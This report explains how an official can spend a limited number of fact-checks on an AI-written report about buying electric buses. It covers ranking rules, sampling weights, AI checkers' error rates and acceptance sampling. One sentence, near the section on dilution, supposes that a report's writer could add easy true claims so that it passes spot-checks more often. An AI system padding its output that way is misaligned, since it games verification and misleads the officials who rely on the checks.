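An official could ask the AI system to rate its confidence in each claim, then check the claims with low ratings. This works only if the ratings vary and tend to be higher for accurate claims. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed, GPT-6 Astra judged whether papers met a long list of integrity criteria and attached a confidence level to each verdict. It recorded 469 failures and marked 438 of them (93%) as high confidence, so the ratings do little to narrow the search, even if they are accurate.

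An answer that is suitably cautious overall can also misdescribe the papers it cites. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether AI systems could tell if earlier papers had already addressed a research question. The systems often described a paper as a near match when it wasn't. Depending on the system, 58% to 90% of these errors were in answers that acknowledged the question was still open.

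Another method is to ask the same question several times and treat differing answers as a warning. A guessed answer may change each time, while one the model has read in a source should stay the same. But a model that misreads a table the same way every time will repeat the same wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both judged 30 of the papers in the benchmark. When a judge assessed the same paper more than once, its verdicts matched in 93% to 100% of cases, but the two judges matched each other in only 82%. So at least one of them was wrong on a good number of criteria where repeating the question would probably not have revealed the error. Asking a different model is likely to reveal more than asking the same one again, though models can share mistakes.

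An automatic checker compares each claim with evidence and flags those it can't confirm. Two studies give enough detail to calculate how much more common errors are among the flagged claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a rule-based program and Claude Opus 5.5 on 211 numbers from agents' papers, 53 of which lacked proper support. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, AI systems rechecked 38 of their own claims that a paper was a near match, and 26 of those claims were wrong.

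| Checker | Claims flagged | Errors among the flagged claims | Errors among the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based program | 126 of 211 | 46 (37%) | 7 of 85 (8%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 42 of 211 | 34 (about 81%) | 19 of about 169 (11%) |
| Systems rechecking their own claims | 24 of 38 | 21 (88%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Opus 5.5 picked out about a fifth of the claims, and these contained 64% of the errors. A random fifth would contain about 20%. The rule-based program missed fewer errors, but most of the numbers it flagged were correct, so its flags are better treated as claims to check than as mistakes.

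If Opus 5.5 did equally well on a bus report with seven false claims out of 80, it would flag about eight claims, which is within the official's budget of ten checks, and four or five of them would be false. If only one claim were false, it would flag about five, and at least four would be false alarms. These estimates are optimistic because Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the model the three most relevant entries from the agent's files, while a checker working on the bus report would have to find its own evidence on the web.

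Larger gains reported in the literature may not come entirely from better choices about what to check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports on using AI flags to guide people who were correcting translations of English sentences into formal logic. In one dataset, 42.5% of the translations were wrong. With guidance, people had to review fewer than 20% of the items to reach 90% accuracy, compared with over 76% without it. But correcting a fifth of the items can raise accuracy from 57.5% to 77.5% at most, so the rest of the improvement must have come from the model's own rewritten translations, which the method also uses. The flags were still informative, since the model rejected only about 3% of the correct translations.

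### Errors that show no warning sign

A claim can be wrong without showing any of the signs above. Suppose the transit agency's study does report that electric buses cost $7,000 a year less to maintain. The figure is about what the official expected, it comes from one document with a working citation, and the sums that use it are correct. But the agency compared new electric buses with 12-year-old diesel buses, and the city would otherwise buy new diesel ones, so the claim is wrong as the report uses it.

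Automatic checkers are weakest at catching real values attached to the wrong thing. All 19 unsupported numbers that Opus 5.5 accepted were errors of this type, while it caught all six numbers that had no source. As models invent less, a growing share of the remaining errors may be ones that look right to both readers and checkers. An official who checks only suspicious claims would have no reason to open the maintenance study, but random selection would give that claim some chance of being checked.

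## How should a limited number of checks be divided among the claims?

For each claim, the official has to weigh how much it matters to the bus decision, how likely it is to be wrong, how long a check would take, and how reliably the check would reveal an error. The claims that matter most are often not the ones most likely to be wrong. For example, the price of a bus matters a great deal, but the writer probably copied it correctly from a supplier's list. The purchase doesn't depend on a startling figure about another city, even though that figure may well be false.

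### A ranking rule

The official can give each claim a priority:

priority = (probability that the claim is wrong × probability that the check would show it × loss if the error stands) ÷ minutes needed

The part in brackets is the loss the official can expect to avoid by making the check. Dividing it by the minutes gives the loss avoided per minute of work. The earlier battery calculation was a simple case of the part in brackets, with a check certain to show the error: 0.10 × 1 × $50,000 = $5,000 per bus.

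You can use any scale for the loss, as long as you use the same one for every claim. In the table below, an error in the headline cost counts as 100. All the inputs are the official's guesses.

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Chance the check shows it | Loss | Minutes | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline cost: an electric bus costs $320,000 more than a diesel one | 0.10 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 0.9 |
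| Surprising side statistic: passenger numbers rose 40% when another city bought electric buses | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Hard-to-source market estimate: a replacement battery costs $150,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 0.225 |
| Definition: a "zero-emission bus" is one with no exhaust | 0.02 | 0.95 | 10 | 3 | 0.063 |

The headline cost comes first. The side statistic is four times as likely to be wrong, but an error in the headline cost would do 20 times as much damage. The definition comes last, even though checking it takes only three minutes.

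Rough guesses are enough. The headline cost would still rank first unless its chance of being wrong were below 4%. The market estimate would overtake the side statistic only if the official could check it in under 25 minutes. Precision matters mainly for claims near the cutoff, where a small change in a guess decides whether the official checks them.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a similar rule for deciding which AI answers a person should review. They use how readily a reviewer could correct the error instead of the chance that the check shows it. They also point out that when checks take different amounts of time, such a ranking is only a shortcut. The exact task is then a knapsack problem, which means finding the set of checks with the highest total value that fits into the time available.

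Suppose the official has 50 minutes left for these four claims. Working down the ranking, the official checks the headline cost and the side statistic in 15 minutes, has too little time left for the market estimate, and checks the definition instead. These three checks avoid an expected loss of 9 + 1.8 + 0.19, or about 11. Checking only the headline cost and the market estimate would take exactly 50 minutes and avoid 9 + 9 = 18. With a short list, the official can find better combinations by trying a few swaps near the cutoff. If the budget limits the number of checks and time doesn't matter, the official can leave out the minutes and rank by the part in brackets.

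The rule also assigns each check a value independently of the others. But one failure can make other checks pointless, as with the conditions for the subsidy, so it makes sense to revise the ranking after any failed check.

Checks can also be more or less thorough. *BudgetVerify* (2026) describes a system that takes each AI answer to a financial question and either leaves it unverified, checks it lightly or solves the problem again from scratch. Initial selective checking raised accuracy substantially, and further checking brought diminishing returns. The official could spend two minutes looking at the source of each important claim before spending 40 minutes on any one of them.

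### Why hard-to-source claims fall down the list

Checking the market estimate would avoid as much expected loss as checking the headline cost (9 in each case), but it ranks third because it takes four times as long. An official who follows the ranking may therefore never reach the claims for which the writer had the least evidence.

Park and colleagues found a similar effect when they built 720 answers from public data on financial tables and scientific claims, made half of them wrong, and used different rankings to choose 144 for review. Ranking by the chance of error alone caught almost as many wrong answers as ranking by the full rule. But the full rule selected about 102 errors that the available evidence was enough to correct, while the simpler ranking selected 43. In one run, however, every answer with a distorted scope fell below the full rule's cutoff because the researchers had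 rated scope errors as hard to correct. When they weighted errors by severity, the full rule left 67% of the harm in place, compared with 55% for the simpler ranking.

The researchers planted these errors and set the scores for severity and ease of correction by hand, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to real reports. But the direction of the effect follows from the formula, and it is a serious drawback for AI-written reports because *NumTrace* found more errors of entity or scope than wrong values.

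Whoever produced the report can save the official some of the searching by supplying the document, page and passage behind the battery price. If that cuts the check to eight minutes and raises the chance of showing an error to 0.8, the priority becomes 0.3 × 0.8 × 60 ÷ 8 = 1.8, twice that of the headline cost.

The official should still open the document, because the writer's account of it is weak evidence. Auditors follow the same principle. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. It also says that questioning the company's staff isn't sufficient by itself.

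Answers to narrow questions are easier to check. The official might ask what size of battery the price refers to, what year it dates from and whether it includes installation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives conditions under which a person with limited resources can judge a model's claim by questioning the model and checking the details it supplies, without assuming the model is honest. Several small checks can succeed where one check of the whole claim fails, but only if each is easy enough to carry out. How reliably people would carry them out has not yet been measured.

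If no evidence arrives, the official can treat the claim as unsupported and count the check as failed. The price may still be right, but the recommendation shouldn't depend on it. The official can replace $150,000 with a pessimistic figure, such as $250,000, and see whether buying still makes sense. With a 12-year warranty it probably would, and the official could leave the price unresolved. Without the warranty, a quote from a battery supplier would be more useful than another search for the writer's source.

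### How DeepFact chose its claims

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) wanted experts to check claims in long AI-written research reports, to build a benchmark for automatic fact-checkers. A report could contain hundreds of claims, and a single difficult claim could take hours to check, so they chose 40 claims from each report, using a method that favours claims that are important or look likely to be wrong.

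The method first rates every claim's importance on a five-level scale and gives each level a share of the checks. The table uses the paper's example shares.

| Level | Effect of removing the claim | Share | Checks out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5. Backbone claim | The report's logic breaks or its main conclusion fails | 40% | 16 |
| 4. Critical support | The argument is much weaker, but the conclusion stands | 35% | 14 |
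| 3. Standard support | The report is moderately weaker | 20% | 8 |
| 2. Minor context | Little or no effect | 5% | 2 |
| 1. Irrelevant or off-topic | The report becomes clearer | 0% | 0 |

The formula rounds each number down, which works for 40 checks but can leave some unassigned with other totals. For the official's ten checks, it gives 4, 3, 2, 0 and 0, leaving one to assign by hand.

Next, an automatic fact-checker running GPT-4.1 judges whether each claim is supported. Supported claims get a weight of 1, and unsupported or doubtful ones get a larger weight, ρ. Huang and colleagues don't give a value for ρ. If a level has fewer claims than its share of the checks, all of its claims go into the sample and the spare checks go to the other levels. For example, a bus report with only six backbone claims would free ten of that level's 16 checks.

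Finally, the method draws claims at random within each level, without picking the same claim twice. The paper gives the chance of including claim *j* as

*w*ⱼ ÷ (sum of the weights of all claims in the level)

When the method draws more than one claim from a level, a claim's chance of ending up in the sample is higher than its chance of being picked in the first draw. Suppose a level has five claims, one flagged with a weight of 3 and four with a weight of 1, and the method draws two. The flagged claim has a 3/7 chance (43%) of being picked first. If another claim is picked first, the remaining weights add up to 6, so the flagged claim has a 3/6 chance of being picked second. Its total chance is 3/7 + (4/7 × 3/6) = 5/7, or 71%. Each of the other claims has a 9/28 chance, or 32%.

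The flagged claim is three times as likely as each of the others to be drawn first, but only 2.2 times as likely to be in the sample. *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement* (Yu, 2010) proves that, in general, the chances of inclusion become more even as the sample grows. Drawing all five claims gives each a 100% chance of inclusion, whatever its weight.

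The two factors in DeepFact's method correspond to the loss and the probability of error in the ranking rule. The method doesn't account for the time a check takes or the chance that it would reveal the error. Its scale also measures the effect of removing a claim, which can differ from the effect of the claim being false. If the bus report had no figure for the subsidy, the official would ask about it, but if the figure were wrong, the official would use it in the calculation. The method does have the advantage of selecting claims partly at random, so a claim that looks unremarkable can still enter the sample.

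### How often do checkers miss errors?

People often accept a false claim even when they check it, so the ranking rule includes the probability that a check would show an error. Auditors count such mistakes as part of "nonsampling risk", and the PCAOB's *AS 2315* warns that an auditor could examine every item and still miss a material misstatement. Calculations about spot-checks often ignore this problem. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), for example, assumes that every check gives the right answer.

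Huang and colleagues measured how often experts judge claims correctly. They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with a first-author publication in their area. The students wrote research questions about their own specialities, AI systems wrote reports answering them, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. A quarter of the claims they then received were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. The students knew that some claims were tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

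About one in five of the test claims was a narrow statement that the researchers had confirmed against its source. The rest were genuine sentences that they had altered to make them false. In one, they changed the frequency of a resistance gene from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In another, they described one of several factors behind students' listening scores as the main factor.

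The experts classified only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. That figure includes their verdicts on the true claims, so it isn't the share of errors they detected. It is also a poor score, because the researchers had altered 120 of the 143 claims, and someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored about 84%.

These numbers put the experts' detection rate between 53% and 73%. The experts misjudged 56 test claims, and at most 23 of those were true claims that they rejected, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 altered claims and detected the rest. If the official were no better than the experts at checking the headline cost, that claim's priority would fall from 0.9 to between 0.5 and 0.7.

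A bus price is probably easier to check than most claims in a scientific report, so 0.9 may still be reasonable for it. The study's result also seems to come from only five experts, since each chose three reports and the test set has 15. Still, it suggests that a knowledgeable reader who looks up a claim may not notice what is wrong with it.

The experts were much more accurate when they reviewed an AI checker's work. In three further rounds, they saw verdicts and reasons from increasingly capable checkers, without being told how good the checkers were, and decided whether to change their own answers. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

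The improvement in the first of these rounds came from experts correcting 32 of their 56 mistakes after seeing a correct machine verdict. They kept 8 other mistakes despite a correct verdict. In the remaining 16 cases the machine was also wrong, and the experts corrected none of those mistakes. They rejected 19 wrong verdicts, but 4 others persuaded them to abandon a correct answer. Since all the experts saw machine verdicts, the study can't show how much a second look alone would have helped.

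This suggests that the official could get an AI checker's verdict and reasons for the most important claims, then examine the evidence wherever the two disagree. Checking the highest-priority claims first also helps, because attention may decline over a long session, as Huang and colleagues saw in a pilot study.

Checkers also flag claims that are correct. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare claims in AI-written medical answers with official guidelines. Depending on how the model searched the guidelines, only 45% to 51% of the claims it flagged were real errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the errors that the researchers eventually confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that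 the smaller model had wrongly flagged.

False alarms reduce the value of a check, and the ranking rule doesn't account for them. Suppose a check wrongly fails 5% of correct claims, and acting on a false alarm does harm of 20 on the scale in the first table. For the headline cost, the expected benefit falls only from 9 to 8.1. For the definition, the expected benefit was 0.19 and the expected harm from a false alarm is 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.98, so the check does more harm than good. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of AI systems that verify citations, similarly concludes that such systems are worth using mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews what they flag. The official can avoid most of the harm by confirming a failure before acting on it.

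### Estimating the error rate from an uneven sample

Excluding the altered claims, 27.0% of the claims in DeepFact's test set were unsupported, a category that includes claims the evidence couldn't settle. The rate across the full reports was probably lower, because the sample favoured claims that an automatic checker had flagged. Similarly, under PCAOB rules, auditors can't project results from specifically chosen items to the entire population.

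Suppose the official checks the seven highest-priority claims and three drawn at random from the other 73. Two of the seven fail, and all three random ones pass. An error rate of 20%, estimated from all ten checks, would have the same bias.

A method that the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952 corrects for such uneven selection. Each failed claim counts as 1/π claims, where π is the chance that the claim had of entering the sample. For a report with *N* claims,

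estimated error rate = (sum of 1/π over the failed claims) ÷ *N*

The weights offset differences in how often claims are selected. A claim with a one in four chance of selection appears in a quarter of all possible samples and counts as four claims when it does, so on average it counts once.

The official was certain to check the top seven claims, so each failure there counts as one. Each of the other 73 had a 3/73 chance, so a failure among them would count as about 24. With two failures in the first group and none in the second, the estimated error rate is 2/80, or 2.5%.

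That estimate could easily be far from the truth. Suppose seven of the 80 claims are false, two among the top seven and five among the rest, so the true error rate is 8.75%. All three randomly checked claims will be true about 81% of the time, giving an estimate of 2.5%. Most of the rest of the time, one will be false, giving an estimate of 33%. Because the weighting removes the bias, the average over all possible draws is exactly 8.75%, but no single draw gives an estimate close to that.

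Masimov and colleagues used the method with a larger sample to find out how many errors remained among claims that their automatic checker had accepted. A second model reviewed 300 of these claims and disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed all 11, along with 89 drawn at random from the other 289, without seeing the models' verdicts.

| | Claims | Reviewed | Wrong | Each wrong claim counts as | Estimated number wrong |
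| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed | 11 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Not disputed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 3.25 | 6.5 |

Pooling the groups gives 5 wrong out of 100, or 5%. The weighted estimate is 9.5 out of 300, or 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. By the paper's own figures, pooling overstates the rate by a factor of about 1.6, although the paper says roughly threefold. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that edit engineering designs, applies the same kind of weights to 800 records reviewed by experts.

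The method works only if every claim has a known chance of selection above zero. If the official checks only the ten claims with the highest priority, the other 70 have no chance of selection, and no weighting can recover their error rate. DeepFact gives irrelevant claims a zero share of the checks, so their error rate can't be recovered either. The weights must also be based on each claim's chance of selection across all draws. In the example with five claims, that chance is 5/7 for the flagged claim, so a failure should count as 7/5, or 1.4 claims. Using the single-draw chance of 3/7 would make it count as 2.3.

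### Why keep some checks for random selection?

The US tax authority, the IRS, audits suspicious tax returns to recover money and a separate random sample to estimate how much tax people underpay in total. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used records from the random audits to simulate using one set of audits for both purposes. Each simulated programme audited 600 returns a year. In the table, bias is how far the average estimate was from the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across repeated simulations.

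| How the programme chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest predicted underpayment only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| A tenth at random, the rest targeted | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| The same, but estimating from the random tenth alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| A known chance for every return, higher for suspicious ones | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
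| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

In the first two rows, a statistical model trained on the audited returns predicted the others. When the programme chose only the most suspicious returns, the model's estimates were badly biased. Choosing a tenth of the audited returns at random cut the bias by more than half and reduced the tax found by about 5%, which is within the margin of error. The random tenth, about 60 returns a year, was too small to give a steady estimate by itself. The method in the fourth row, which uses Horvitz-Thompson weighting, did somewhat better. It found about as much tax with a smaller spread.

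An official with ten checks is in a much weaker position than an agency with 600. Two or three random checks of a single report will reveal little about its error rate, and each uses up a check that could have gone to a claim the ranking favours. There is still some reason to make them, because they are the official's only evidence about claims that seemed safe, such as the misleading maintenance figure. They may also deter carelessness if the writer knows about them in advance.

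Random checks are much more worthwhile if the city commissions a report from the same system every month. Three random checks a month make 36 a year. If about 9% of claims are false and the reports are similar, the standard error of the estimated error rate falls from 16 percentage points with three checks to about 5 with 36. The official should record these checks separately from the targeted ones and note how many claims each was drawn from.

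The same records can improve the ranking. Before each random check, the official can write down how likely the claim seems to be wrong. If those guesses average 3% but 4 of the 36 claims fail, the official has probably been too trusting of claims that look ordinary. Raising the estimates for such claims would move the important ones up the list, including some the official would otherwise have left unchecked.

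## What does it mean when every checked claim passes?

Suppose the official checks ten of the bus report's 80 claims and finds nothing wrong. This is some evidence that the report is accurate, but a report with several false claims will often pass ten checks too. The strength of the evidence depends on how the official chose the ten claims and how reliable the checks are. The simplest case is random selection with perfect checks.

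### The chance of missing every error

If two of the 80 claims are false and the official checks ten at random, 70 claims remain unchecked. The first false claim is among them with probability 70/80. If it is, the second is among the other 69 unchecked claims with probability 69/79. The official therefore misses both with probability

70/80 × 69/79 ≈ 0.76

Each further false claim adds another factor (68/78, then 67/77, and so on).

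| False claims among the 80 | Chance that all ten checks pass |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 38% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 5% |

Ten checks will usually expose a very bad report, but they often miss a handful of errors. If the bus report has about seven false claims, like the reports of 2025, it will pass all ten checks more than a third of the time.

### How many errors could remain?

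The official can also work out which error rates would make ten passes surprising. In a very long report where a share *p* of the claims is false, ten random checks all pass with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, which statisticians would call the 95% upper limit on the error rate. For a report of 80 claims, the limit is slightly lower, at 19 false claims, or 24%.

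The probability that the error rate is below 26% depends partly on what the official knew about such reports beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The error rate is probably much lower than 26%, which is a limit and not an estimate.

For larger samples, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* clean checks. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, using the facts that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For ten checks the rule gives 30%, which is too high. For the 36 random checks that the city could make over a year of monthly reports, it gives 8.3%, close to the exact figure of 8.0%.

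Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. When a trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. When a report passes its spot-checks, it likewise matters how many claims the reader checked and how thoroughly.

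### The predictive value of a pass

In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Feliks Bańka and Jarosław Chudziak calculate what they call the predictive value of a pass, which is the probability that a report is reliable given that it has passed.

Their model has two types of report. A reliable report has no false or unsupported claims, and an unreliable one has *f* of them among its *n* claims. Before checking, the reader gives the report a probability *p* of being reliable. The reader then checks *b* claims at random, never the same one twice, and the report passes if none of them fails. A reliable report always passes. An unreliable one passes with probability

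*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) ÷ C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. This is the chance of missing every error, so it gives the same figures as the table above. Bayes's rule then gives

predictive value of a pass = *p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*]

A hypothetical set of 200 reports has 80 claims in each. Half the reports are reliable, and the other half contain two false claims each. After ten checks per report, all 100 reliable reports pass, and so do about 76 of the unreliable ones. Of the 176 that pass, 100 are reliable, so the predictive value of a pass is 57%. Before checking, the official had a 50% chance of holding a reliable report, so two and a half hours of checking have added seven percentage points. If the unreliable reports had five false claims each, the predictive value would be 67%. The official learns less from a pass when unreliable reports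 contain few errors, because the checks are more likely to miss them.

Whether 57% is enough depends on the stakes. If relying on a reliable report gains *V* and relying on an unreliable one loses *L*, Bańka and Chudziak show that the reader should accept the report only when the predictive value is at least *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*). At 57%, the official should accept it if the loss is no more than about 1.3 times the gain. Before any checks, at 50%, the official would have accepted it if the loss were no larger than the gain. A pass therefore changes the decision only if the loss is between 1 and about 1.3 times the gain.

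### Why true claims can make a pass less informative

Suppose the bus report originally had 40 claims, two of them false. Ten random checks would miss both errors 56% of the time, and a pass would have a predictive value of 64%. If the writer then added 40 true claims about the history of the city's buses and left the errors in place, ten checks would miss both errors 76% of the time, and the predictive value would fall to 57%.

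Bańka and Chudziak prove that this happens in general. They write *q* as a product with one factor for each check:

*q* = (*n* − *f*)/*n* × (*n* − *f* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × …

Each factor is the chance that the next claim checked is true, given that the earlier ones were. With two errors, the first factor is 78/80 in a report of 80 claims and 79/81 if one more true claim is added. Every factor moves closer to 1 as the report grows, so *q* rises. Since *q* appears only in the denominator of the predictive value, the predictive value falls. The exception is a report too short for the checks to miss every error. If two of 11 claims are false, ten checks must include at least one of them, so a pass proves that the report is reliable.

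The table applies the formulas to unreliable reports with two errors, starting from even odds.

| Claims in the report | Chance that an unreliable report passes five checks | Predictive value after five passes | Checks needed for a value of 0.8 | Checks needed for a value of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
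| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

The official would have to check half the report, whatever its length, to reach 0.8. Bańka and Chudziak also give an approximation for the number of checks, (*n*/*f*) × ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the highest acceptable chance that an unreliable report passes. It works only when the checks cover a small part of the report. For a value of 0.9 with 80 claims, it gives 88 checks, more than there are claims.

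They tested the model on artificial reports made by combining claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset that labels whether text and tables support each claim. For each setting, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable reports and simulated 20 rounds of random checks on each. When unreliable reports contained two errors and five claims were checked, the share of them that passed rose from 22.0% at 10 claims to 88.0% at 80, and the predictive value fell from 0.820 to 0.532. Results were almost identical on FEVER, a similar dataset that uses only text. For 80-claim reports with five errors, increasing the number of checks from three to ten raised the predictive value from 0.550 to 0.667.

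These results were almost certain to match the formula closely, because the simulated checks used the datasets' own labels, so they were always right, and did not depend on how the claims were worded. The tests confirm the arithmetic, but they do not show that real AI-written reports behave like the model. Bańka and Chudziak say they did not evaluate real reports.

In one of their tests, length alone had only a small effect. When a fifth of the claims in every unreliable report were false, however long it was, the predictive value after five checks fell from 0.819 at 10 claims to 0.761 at 80. The large drop occurs when the added claims are more accurate than the rest. Background claims may well be more accurate, since they are often easy to look up. The official can avoid most of the dilution by leaving the history of the city's buses out of the draw and choosing at random from the claims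 about the purchase. A writer could also deliberately add easy claims so that the report passes more often.

### Does a reliable report have to be perfect?

The model counts a report with one trivial error as unreliable, but the official would probably be happy with such a report. A more useful comparison is between the two cases that the official couldn't tell apart at the start, a report with one false claim and a report with seven. If they are equally likely beforehand, ten passes make the better case 70% likely:

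0.875 ÷ (0.875 + 0.377) ≈ 0.70

That is close to the 73% the original formula would give if the better reports had no errors. But one in eight of the better reports fails the checks, so a single failure no longer proves that a report belongs to the worse group.

Even odds may also be too optimistic for a long report. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, a 10-claim report is free of errors 82% of the time, but an 80-claim report only 20% of the time. If ten of the 80 claims are checked and pass, that chance rises only to 24%, because the other 70 are as doubtful as before. Passes are evidence about unchecked claims only if some reports are more accurate than others, since a pass then makes it more likely that the official has one of the more accurate ones.

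The model also counts all errors as equally serious, but an error in the battery-life claim or the subsidy claim could change the decision. By the same calculation as for two false claims, ten random checks leave both of these claims unchecked 76% of the time. An official could see all ten checks pass and still have no evidence about either one.

### When the checks can miss errors

All the figures so far assume that checking a false claim always reveals the error. Suppose it does so only 60% of the time, a rate consistent with DeepFact's results for its experts. If five of the 80 claims are false, checking ten different claims at random will then miss all five about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for perfect checks. If the odds were even before checking, the predictive value of a pass falls from 67% to 60%.

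More checks can't fully make up for this. If the official checked all 80 claims once and two were false, the checks would miss both errors 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. The predictive value could then be at most 1 ÷ 1.16, or 0.86, which is below the target of 0.9. To reach the target, the official would need better checks or a second checker likely to notice different errors.

A pass means almost nothing when the check is very weak. If the official only checked that each number appeared somewhere in the cited source, the checks might catch about 10% of errors, as a similar check did in a test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. A report with five false claims would then pass ten such checks 94% of the time, and the predictive value would be 52%.

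Two careful judges can also apply different standards. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge assess a sample of papers. It ranked the groups of agents in the same order as the benchmark's official judge but passed twice as many papers. "Ten out of ten passed" therefore means little unless the checker also records what counted as a pass.

False alarms have much less effect on what a pass means. They mainly cause good reports to fail. If 5% of checks on true claims wrongly fail, a report with no errors passes all ten checks only 60% of the time.

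### When the official chose the claims deliberately

Suppose the recommendation depends on ten claims, including those about the battery and the subsidy, and the official uses every available check on them. If all ten are true, the official may be justified in buying the buses even if many of the other 70 claims are false. Errors in those 70 wouldn't change the decision, unless many small ones add up or the report relies on something it never states.

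Suppose each of the ten checked claims has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are true is then about 60%. If each check catches an error 60% of the time and all ten claims pass, that chance rises to 81%. If all ten pass a second, independent round, it rises to 92%, so rechecking these claims can be a better use of time than moving on to minor ones. The second round has to be independent because someone who misread a study once may well misread it again.

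The official has still learned almost nothing about the other 70 claims. If each of those also has a 5% chance of being wrong, three or four are probably false, just as before the checks. This matters if a colleague later reuses the report's passenger figures in a different project because the report "passed". The official should say which claims passed, so that nobody assumes the rest were checked too.

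If the official checks the most suspicious claims and they all pass, he or she can infer that the others are right too only if suspicion is a good guide to error. The misleading maintenance figure showed no warning signs, so the official could check every suspicious claim without catching it.

Auditors treat the two groups separately. The PCAOB tells them to examine individually any item that is too risky to leave to a sample, such as one that could be materially misstated on its own, and to sample only from the rest. Suppose the official again makes seven targeted checks and three random ones, and all ten pass. Only the three random passes are direct evidence about the other 73 claims, and that evidence is very weak, because the 95% upper limit is 45 false claims out of 73.

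### Acceptance sampling

Factories faced a version of this problem a century ago. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) sets out the methods that the Bell telephone company used to inspect manufactured parts. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch. If the sample has no more than an allowed number of defects, the inspector accepts the batch. Otherwise, someone inspects every remaining part and replaces the bad ones.

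Their consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch that is barely unacceptable, and they usually set it at 10%. The table shows how many clean checks their method requires for a batch the size of the bus report.

| Unacceptable error rate | Clean checks needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 |
| 5% | 37 |
| 4% | 44 |
| 3% | 55 |
| 2% | 70 |

Dodge and Romig calculated these figures for batches of up to 100, so a report of 80 claims needs slightly fewer checks (35 instead of 37 at the 5% level). At the same 10% risk, the official's ten clean checks rule out only error rates of 20% or more.

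Insisting that every check passes can also be wasteful. Dodge and Romig describe batches of 1,000 parts in which 0.45% are normally defective and 3% would be unacceptable. An inspector who samples 75 parts and allows no defects will reject 29% of normal batches and inspect an average of 340 parts per batch, including the full inspection of rejected batches. Sampling 170 parts and allowing two defects gives the same protection, but rejects only 4% of normal batches and reduces the average to 205 parts.

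NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, says the main purpose of sampling is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to measure its quality. The protection comes largely from correcting the batches that fail. Suppose the city checks ten random claims in each monthly report and, whenever one fails, checks all 80 and corrects every error. If each report has seven false claims, 38% of the reports pass with all seven intact and the rest end up with none, which leaves an average of 2.6 errors per report. With two false claims per report the average is 1.5, and with 20 it is 0.9, because nearly all such reports fail and get corrected. Seven is the worst case, so the average can't exceed 2.6, or about 3% of claims, no matter how many false claims the writer makes. Dodge and Romig call this type of guarantee the average outgoing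 quality limit.

The guarantee takes a lot of time, since the city would have to check 62% of the seven-error reports in full, at twenty hours each. It also doesn't apply to any individual report that passes, and it depends on assumptions that suit telephone parts better than claims. Dodge and Romig assume that inspectors never overlook a defect and that the defects they count together are about equally serious. They also note that sampling may be unsuitable for features vital to a product, where inspectors can check every piece. In the bus report, the vital features are the claims about the battery and the subsidy.

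### Deciding when to stop

The official doesn't have to fix the number of checks in advance. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for examining cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. The investigator first decides what risks of error to accept. After each case, the investigator compares how probable the results so far would be under each of two hypotheses, and stops when the ratio of those probabilities goes above an upper limit or below a lower one.

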